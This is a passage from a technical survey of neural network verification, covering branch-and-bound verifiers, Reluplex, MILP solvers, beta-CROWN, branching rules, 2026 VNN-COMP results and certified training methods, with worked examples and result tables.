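- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 = x1 + x2. The second neuron still has the triangle bound h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This reaches 3 at (1, 1).

The split does not change the bound in the case z1 ≥ 0, so the verifier splits that case again, on z2. The output is y = x1 + x2 if z2 ≤ 0 and y = 2·x1 if z2 ≥ 0, and both are at most 2.

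| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input box | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole box, so y never exceeds 2.5. With only two neurons, branch and bound saves nothing, because it took five LPs and checking all four on/off combinations would have taken four. But in a network with 50 unstable neurons, proving one case after ten splits covers up to 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion.

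The method is complete because the network is linear once the verifier has split every unstable neuron. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites an argument by Bunel and colleagues that other exact verifiers of the time were special cases of branch and bound. These verifiers differ in when they split and how they compute bounds.

### Reluplex: repairing before splitting

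Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, delays splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, which can search for a feasible point by starting from values that violate some constraints and fixing the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). To correct a mismatch, it changes one variable to match the other, then repairs any constraints this breaks.

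Take the false claim that y never exceeds 1.5. To refute it, Reluplex can look for an input with y ≥ 1.6, starting with every variable at zero. One possible sequence of repairs is:

1. Raise y to 1.6. To keep y = h1 + h2, raise h1 to 1.6 as well.
2. The first ReLU now has h1 = 1.6 but z1 = 0. Raise z1 to 1.6.
3. To keep z1 = x1 + x2 with both inputs at most 1, set x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.6. This makes z2 = 0.4.
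4. The second ReLU now has z2 = 0.4 but h2 = 0. Raise h2 to 0.4, which raises y to 2.

Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.6) is a real counterexample, and the search found it without splitting. But repairs can undo one another, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its on and off cases after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on the variables during the search. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed all the others as on or off.

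Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and outputs scores for five manoeuvres, where the lowest score is the best. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Each proof took about 37,000 splits, compared with 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

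Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to convolutional networks. But the original ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three tools solved all 186 of those included in the 2026 competition, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### MILP solvers and the value of good bounds

A general-purpose MILP solver such as Gurobi also uses branch and bound. It relaxes every 0-1 variable to the range from 0 to 1, solves the LP, picks a variable a with a fractional value, and splits the problem into one case with a = 0 and another with a = 1. It also adds cutting planes.

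Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi on eight simple, solvable problems about two ACAS Xu networks. It solved three in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. Judging from its logs, it failed whenever it needed to split a problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

But Tjeng and colleagues later used a MILP solver to find the nearest adversarial examples for image classifiers, and were 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They attribute their speed to tight formulations and to careful computation of l and u before the search starts. For the network with 4,804 ReLUs from the earlier section, they compared their usual bounds, which hold in the box around one image, with bounds that hold for every possible image:

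| Bounds valid for | Mean cases explored | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| The box around the image | 1.9 | 3.5 s |
| Every possible image | 650 | 58 s |

The second time leaves out about an hour of initial work, whose results the solver could reuse for every image. With the tighter bounds, the solver spent nearly all its time computing l and u. The search took only 0.08 seconds per image, and for at least half the images the solver explored no cases.

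This let Tjeng and colleagues determine the exact robustness of an MNIST classifier over a whole test set for the first time. At ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the rest. They also verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable within the input box. But Salman and colleagues' experiments showed that the same approach often runs out of time on a small network if training has not made it easy to verify.

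### Split constraints in a backward pass

A verifier that splits thousands of times needs the speed of backward passes, but a standard backward pass ignores the sign conditions that splits add. This can make the verifier incomplete, because its bound may still be too loose after it has split every neuron.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by giving each split condition a multiplier β ≥ 0, just as GCP-CROWN later did for cutting planes. Suppose that the pass is computing a lower bound on the margin and reaches a split neuron with coefficient â on its output:

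- If the neuron is on, the coefficient on z would normally be â. β-CROWN uses â − β. This subtracts βz, which is not negative because z ≥ 0.
- If the neuron is off, the coefficient on z would normally be 0. β-CROWN uses β. This adds βz, which is not positive because z ≤ 0.

Both changes can only lower the function within the case, so the result is a valid lower bound for every β ≥ 0. The pass then continues to the input as before. The verifier uses a few gradient steps to improve the multipliers and the slopes α jointly, and can stop at any time.

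To see what this gains, suppose the small network had a third neuron with pre-activation z3 = x1 + 2·x2, and consider the case z1 ≤ 0. Over the whole box, z3 can reach 3, at the input (1, 1). But that input has z1 = 2, so it doesn't belong to this case. For an upper bound the signs reverse, and we subtract β·z1:

z3 ≤ x1 + 2·x2 − β(x1 + x2).

| β | Right-hand side | Upper bound on z3 |
|---|---|---|
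| 0 | x1 + 2·x2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 | 2 |
| 1 | x2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3·x1 − 2·x2 | 5 |

The true maximum in this case is 1, at (−1, 1), so β = 1 gives the exact bound. The bound from β = 4 is looser but still valid.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty cases. Suppose another neuron has pre-activation z4 = x1 + x2 − 1, and the verifier considers the case where z1 ≤ 0 and z4 ≥ 0. No input satisfies both conditions. Giving both conditions the same multiplier β adds β(z4 − z1) = −β to the upper bound on any quantity. A large enough β therefore pushes the bound below any threshold, and the verifier can discard the case.

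With l and u fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as an LP with the split conditions. As with α-CROWN, also adjusting l and u can give a better bound than the LP's. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound ran up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with an LP solver. If time runs out, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still valid for the whole problem, so the program also works as an incomplete verifier.

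Clip-and-Verify is a more recent addition, which its developers describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the neurons for the rest. Ehlers's tightening, which proved the small network's property without any splits, had a similar effect. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both problem size and running time when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which can prove that a controlled system is stable.

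### Which neuron to split

In the small network, z1 and z2 are symmetric, so splitting on either first gives the same bounds. In larger networks, a bad choice can produce thousands of unnecessary cases. One widely used rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) tests a few of the best candidates by computing bounds for the cases they would create, which takes more time per split but usually leads to fewer splits.

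*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes a rule called DRG, which chooses neurons to split based on where the proof failed. The backward pass ends with a linear function of the input, whose worst point in the box is easy to find. If the real network behaves correctly at that point, the relaxation must be too loose there. DRG favours neurons whose upper line is far above the true ReLU at that point and whose output strongly affects the bound. It ignores errors from the lower line because the verifier can reduce those by adjusting α.

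In their example, two neurons affect the bound equally, but one has bounds [−2, 18] and the other [−4, 4]. A rule based on width would split the first. At a failure point with z = 8 for the wide neuron and z = 0 for the narrow one, however, the upper lines exceed the true outputs by 1 and 2 respectively, so splitting the narrow neuron removes the larger error.

They tested all three rules in the same verifier. The table gives the mean number of splits and the mean time per problem:

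| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG is far better than BaBSR on the deep network but worse on the wide one. FSB always needs the fewest splits, but it is the slowest on the deep network. These comparisons use means, which a few hard problems dominate. Even on the base network, the median number of splits was at most 52 for every rule, and on the deep network BaBSR's median was 1.

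One variant of DRG measured a neuron's influence by the gradient of the real network instead of the coefficients from the backward pass. It needed a mean of more than 310,000 splits on the deep network, compared with 8 for DRG. A ReLU that is off has a gradient of zero, so this variant assigns zero influence to neurons that matter to the relaxation but are off at the failure point.

### The 2026 competition

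VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools finished in the order α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools. Its regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote. The benchmarks included image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection and controllers for physical systems.

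A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400. These are the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
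|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and cutting planes with branch and bound on a GPU. It also won in 2021. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools used this general approach.

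Several verifiers still use LP or MILP solvers. NeuralSAT solves LPs with Gurobi, nnenum uses the open-source GLPK, and n2v solves LPs in batches with HiGHS. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a MILP solver after computing l and u with its own backward passes. Vibecheck also includes MILP solving, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass difficult cases to a MILP solver.

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines most of the known techniques with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its creators describe as "maybe new". It finished only 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, which several research groups had developed over years, and it gave no wrong answers in the regular track. More than half of the gap came from one benchmark of 45 problems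 about traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

Comparing SuperSimple with the winner, α,β-CROWN, gives a rough idea of what branching adds. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without branching if those fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties, partly because the organisers counted it as participating in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one problem, α,β-CROWN still proved about three times as many properties (1,607 compared with 544). Not all of this gap comes from branching, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and lacks α,β-CROWN's cutting planes and MILP solver.

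The value of branching also varies between benchmarks. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### What remains out of reach

α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 problems unsolved, and 205 of them were in seven benchmarks about image networks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
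|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 23 |
| Certifiably trained classifiers | 60 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 9 |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 6 |

Size alone does not explain which networks are hard to verify. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, while α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million. Difficulty also varied by tool. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties. No tool proved any properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, which use a sign function that jumps between two values.

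Time limits also matter, since the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems allowed only about 100 seconds each on average. But some properties of certifiably trained networks remain unsettled even after 1,000 seconds.

None of the benchmarks involves verifying a full-sized language model. The closest is safeNLP, which concerns safety-related sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies a 30-number version of that list. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of these problems, but the proofs cover only the small classifier and don't show whether the language model places every rewording of a sentence inside the verified box.

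## Training networks against the bound

The verifiers described so far try to prove properties of a network that has already been trained. Training can also make the proof easier by including the bound in the objective.

### Why ordinary training is not enough

Ordinary training minimizes a network's loss only on the training images themselves. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network this way, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. A PGD attack with ε = 0.1 raised the error to 81.68%, and their bound could not certify any image. Most of the images had an adversarial example, so no valid bound could have certified them.

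Adversarial training, which trains the network on the examples that PGD finds, removes much of this vulnerability but does little to make robustness easier to prove. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks with ε = 2/255. It classified 86.76% of the unaltered images correctly and 73.98% under a PGD attack with 100 restarts. α,β-CROWN, with up to 300 seconds per image, proved robustness for only 1.5% of the 1,000 images they tested. For a larger network, accuracy under PGD was 74.06% and the proven share was 0.2%.

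About 18% of the neurons in the first of these networks were unstable. Each unstable neuron loosens the bound and adds another neuron for branch and bound to split. Adversarial training does not penalize unstable neurons.

### The bound as a loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's scores are on an image. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. If m_r is the margin of the correct class over rival r, the cross-entropy is

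log(1 + Σ exp(−m_r)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. It is close to zero when every margin is large and grows when any margin falls.

For robustness, we want the loss to be small at the worst input in the box. Finding that input is as hard as exact verification, so Wong and Kolter replace each margin by the lower bound J_r from their backward pass. The result is the robust loss:

log(1 + Σ exp(−J_r)).

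This loss is never less than the worst-case cross-entropy. At any permitted input, each margin m_r is at least J_r, so exp(−m_r) is at most exp(−J_r). Replacing m_r with J_r therefore cannot decrease the sum or its logarithm. This holds at every input in the box, including the worst one. The same argument works for any loss that depends only on the differences between scores and never falls when a rival class's score rises.

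The robust loss can exceed the true worst-case loss for two reasons. First, each bound J_r may be loose. Second, the robust loss combines the lowest margins against all rival classes as if a single input produced them, but those margins may occur at different inputs.

In the small network there is only one rival, with the margin 2.5 − y, so only the first reason applies:

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Cross-entropy |
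|---|---|---|
| At the unperturbed input (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| True minimum over the box | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Lower bound from the LP's dual | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| Lower bound from intervals | −1.5 | 1.701 |

A robust loss below log 2, or about 0.693, is enough to certify robustness, because the sum of the terms exp(−J_r) is then less than 1 and every J_r must be positive. Neither bound in the table is below log 2, although the network is robust.

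### One training step

Wong and Kolter train on batches of 50 images. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Compute l and u for every hidden neuron on every image, at the current ε.
2. Run the backward pass for each rival class to get the bounds J_r.
3. Put the bounds into the robust loss and average it over the batch.
4. Differentiate the average with respect to every weight, including the weight's effect on l and u, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

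Some training runs at ε = 0.1 got stuck, depending on the random initial weights. Starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 passes through the training set fixed every stuck run.

The small network can be trained with two adjustable weights, w and v, that both start at 1. The weight w multiplies both pre-activations and v multiplies the output, so y = v(h1 + h2). For positive weights, the LP's upper bound on y is 3wv, while the true maximum is 2wv. The robust loss is log(1 + exp(3wv − 2.5)), and its initial derivative with respect to each weight is 1.87. With a step size of 0.05, one gradient step reduces both weights to 0.907. This lowers the upper bound on y to 2.47, which certifies the network because it is below 2.5.

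The network was already robust before this step, so training lowered the true maximum of y from 2 to 1.64 only because the bound was loose. With interval bounds, which give y ≤ 4wv, the weights would have to shrink until the true maximum was 1.25. In a real classifier, the weights also have to separate the classes, so changing them to satisfy a loose bound can reduce accuracy.

### Convex in the activations, not in the weights

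Although the robust loss comes from an LP, training a network to minimize it is not an LP. When a verifier bounds a trained network, the weights are constants and the activations are unknown, so z = Wh + b is a linear constraint. During training the weights are unknown too, so Wh contains products of unknowns and the constraint is no longer linear.

The set of weights that pass the test is not convex, even in the two-weight example. Weights pass when the bound, 3wv, is at most 2.5. Both (w, v) = (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2) give 2.4 and pass. Their midpoint, (1.2, 1.2), gives 4.32 and fails, and y really does exceed 2.5 there. Gradient descent can get stuck on such a problem and is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

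This doesn't affect soundness. However badly the training went, each J_r is a valid bound for the weights that it produced.

### What Wong and Kolter achieved

The table compares ordinary training with training on the robust loss. The last column counts every test example without a certificate as an error, so no attack within ε can cause a higher error rate. HAR contains sensor readings from people doing various activities, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

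| Dataset and ε | Training | Error without perturbation | Error under PGD | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
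| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The MNIST result was a large advance in 2018, when the only other robust error bound that Wong and Kolter knew of for this problem was 35%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, training for the guarantee more than doubled the error on unaltered images.

Training made the bound tight by simplifying the network. In the MNIST classifier, few neurons in each layer were unstable for a typical image, and about 90% of the third layer's neurons were always off. Many weights in the convolutional filters were close to zero, and some filters vanished. Wong and Kolter attribute this to the term ε‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₁ in the bound, which penalises the network's total sensitivity to its inputs.

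Training took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Detecting attacks, with false alarms

Certifying a test image usually requires its correct class, which is unknown when the network is in use. Wong and Kolter's detector therefore checks whether the network's predicted class can be certified, and flags the image if it can't.

Flagging every input whose ε-box cannot be certified catches every successful attack within ε on an image that the network originally classified correctly. Suppose an attacker moves such an image x to x′, and the network gives x′ the wrong class. The original x lies in the ε-box around x′, and the network gives x a different class, so no sound method can certify that box.

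The detector also flags unaltered images. On MNIST, 5.82% of the test images have no certificate for their correct class, and the network misclassifies 1.80%. The detector therefore flags at least 4.02% of unaltered images even though the network classifies them correctly. In total it flags at most 5.82%, depending on how many of the misclassified images also fail the test. On Fashion-MNIST, the same subtraction gives a false-alarm rate of at least 12.8%. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, the detector would flag every correctly classified image.

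### Larger inputs and fewer unstable neurons

The bounds depend on the sum of absolute values ‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₁ for every hidden neuron, and computing it exactly means tracking one row for each input coordinate. Wong and Kolter suggested using random projections to avoid this, and Wong and colleagues developed the idea later in 2018.

The random projection method relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If each entry of a vector a is multiplied by an independent standard Cauchy random number, the sum of the results is distributed like a single Cauchy number multiplied by ‖a‖₁, and the median of its absolute value is exactly ‖a‖₁. One can therefore estimate the norm for each neuron by passing, say, 50 random vectors through the layers instead of 784 rows for an MNIST image, and taking the median of the 50 absolute results. The computation then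 no longer grows with the number of input coordinates in the same way. The estimate may be too low, however, so a certificate for the trained network still requires the exact sum.

Xiao and colleagues (2019) made networks easier for exact verifiers to check by penalising unstable neurons directly. Their ReLU-stability loss adds −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron with input bounds [l, u], where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The product l·u is positive for a stable neuron and negative for an unstable one, where it equals minus twice the area of the triangle relaxation. A neuron with bounds [−2, 2] adds 0.995 to the loss, one with [−0.5, 3.5] adds 0.64, and one with [1, 3] subtracts almost 1.

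Han and Kim tested this loss in combination with a more drastic method called linearity grafting, which replaces some ReLUs by linear functions with trainable slopes. A linear function needs no relaxation. The results for their first CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 2/255, were:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 86.76% | 73.98% | 1.5% | 17.75% |
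| With grafting | 77.73% | 61.52% | 35.3% | 5.99% |
| With grafting and ReLU-stability loss | 77.04% | 61.60% | 41.3% | 6.06% |
| Han and Kim's full method | 69.39% | 55.88% | 50.6% | 2.94% |

The last two rows also include weight pruning and a penalty on large weights. These additions may explain the improvement in the third row, since the share of unstable neurons did not fall there. Han and Kim's method grafts the neurons with the most influence on the next layer and adds its own instability penalty. It led to the most verified images, but standard accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than with adversarial training alone.

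### The paradox of certified training

Wong and Kolter dismissed interval bounds as essentially vacuous for networks with several layers. Other researchers trained on them anyway, using a loss of the same form, but with each J_r computed by IBP. Interval bounds are useless for an ordinary network, but training on them can change the weights enough to make the bounds useful.

A tighter relaxation should work better because it forces fewer unnecessary changes. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this by training the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3 and certifying each result with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they used each relaxation to certify an ordinarily trained network at many radii and computed the area under the resulting curve, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

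| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox keeps exact linear relations through weighted sums and stable neurons, but replaces the output of each unstable neuron by the interval from 0 to u. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden neurons' l and u, then a single CROWN backward pass for the margin. This makes its running time grow linearly with depth, whereas CROWN's grows quadratically.

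IBP also came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so hBox can certify any weights that IBP can. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. It came out three points lower, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, so a lack of suitable networks is not the obstacle either.

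### Jumps and valleys

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. The first is discontinuity, meaning a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. The second is sensitivity, their term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights.

One of their examples is a single neuron, f = max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and one weight, w. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of f is 1. The relaxations give these lower bounds:

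| w | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The pre-activation z lies between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 when w is at most 0 and h ≥ z when w is positive, so its bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0. Just to the left of the drop, the bound is flat and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent will therefore cross the drop if another part of the loss pushes w slightly to the right.

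Wong and Kolter's relaxation has no jump, because the slope of its lower line, u/(u − l) = (1 + w)/2, changes gradually with w. The bound includes this slope multiplied by w − 1, which makes it (1 + w²)/2. The bound is lowest, and therefore worst, at w = 0, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent can stall.

In deeper networks, the slopes depend on earlier bounds, which depend on earlier slopes, so the formula for the bound becomes very complicated. If the first layer's weights shift along a fixed direction, the IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of the shift, while the CROWN bound and Wong and Kolter's bound are ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula for the degree of these polynomials allows values up to 60,000. This is a worst case, and a high-degree function is not always rough, but their plots for trained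 networks show more jumps and curvature for the tighter relaxations.

Removing one defect from a relaxation tends to create another. For example, using h ≥ z for every unstable neuron stops CROWN from switching lines at w = 0, but it loosens the bound and makes it jump when a neuron becomes permanently off. None of the modified relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than IBP.

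### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss is the problem, one remedy is to smooth it. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a normal distribution. This average is continuous and differentiable even when the loss has jumps.

In the single-neuron example, smoothing CROWN's bound with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the sudden drop into a steep slope. At w = 0, the smoothed bound is about 0.54 and falls by about 3.5 per unit of w, so the gradient points away from the drop before w crosses it.

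Averaging over millions of weights exactly is impossible, so the paper tests two approximations. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at 256 randomly perturbed versions of the network, in pairs on opposite sides of the current weights, and estimates the gradient from the differences. The table gives certified accuracies for a small convolutional network. This time an exact verifier, MN-BaB, certified the networks from every training method, so the choice of relaxation mattered only in training.

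| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, smoothed with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothed CROWN does better at the two small radii and worse at the two large ones. Its margins at the small radii are narrow, and PGPE had the advantage of starting from an adversarially trained network. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger simplification that loose bounds impose.

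The second approximation, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed points. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE but has a weaker justification, because gradients contain no information about jumps. In the single-neuron example, averaging them at w = 0 gives about +0.5 instead of −3.5, which has the wrong sign. RGS still worked well in the experiments. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, at ε = 2/255, smoothed CROWN reached 59.34% certified and 72.64% standard accuracy. MTL-IBP, the best IBP-based method tested on the same network, reached 56.36% and 70.60%.

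The paradox also seems to depend on the network and the verifier. On a network with 281,000 weights, CROWN with ordinary gradients reached 53.16% certified accuracy at the same radius, compared with 45.36% for IBP.

The interval methods still scale better to large networks. Computing CROWN bounds throughout training required too much computation for CNN7, a network with 17 million weights, but MTL-IBP could train it and reached 63.24%.

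### Mixing attacks with intervals

CROWN-IBP was an early compromise. In its full form, training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually shifts to the plain IBP bound. This often works better than training with IBP alone. Researchers still use the basic method. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, trains a CIFAR-10 network with it for 200 passes through the data, raising ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 100.

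Most of the best current methods combine IBP with adversarial training. The loss at a PGD example can't exceed the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss can't be below it. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls a loss expressive if a parameter α can move it continuously from the first to the second. Two simple examples are:

- MTL-IBP, which averages the losses: (1 − α) times the PGD loss plus α times the IBP loss.
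- CC-IBP, which averages the margins with the same proportions and computes the cross-entropy of the result.

If PGD finds the true worst input for the small network, then with α = 0.1 the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 · 0.474 + 0.1 · 1.701 = 0.597. For CC-IBP, the averaged margin is 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · (−1.5) = 0.3, so the loss is 0.554. Both losses are much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.474 than the IBP loss of 1.701 is, so they put less pressure on the network to shrink its weights. The small IBP term still pushes the network towards weights that are easier to bound.

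The MTL-IBP loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. If PGD gets stuck on the flat part of the small network, where y = 0, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.241, well below the true worst case. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, so a verifier has to prove it after training, usually with branch and bound.

Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) instead replaces the PGD term of the loss with one that trains the network to reproduce, on the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives to the clean image. It leaves the IBP term unchanged. In a common setup, matching these probabilities raised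 certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points compared with matching the hidden layer.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues list the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
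|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those took about 35 days of computing time. The verifier now limits some of these results as much as the training does. At ε = 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide CIFAR-10 network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but either network could be more robust.

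The guarantees remain weak at larger radii. At a radius of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, the networks misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed images, and only about 35% of images are both correctly classified and certified robust.

Han and Kim's experiments with a smaller CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 allow a comparison on the same architecture:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
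|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% |

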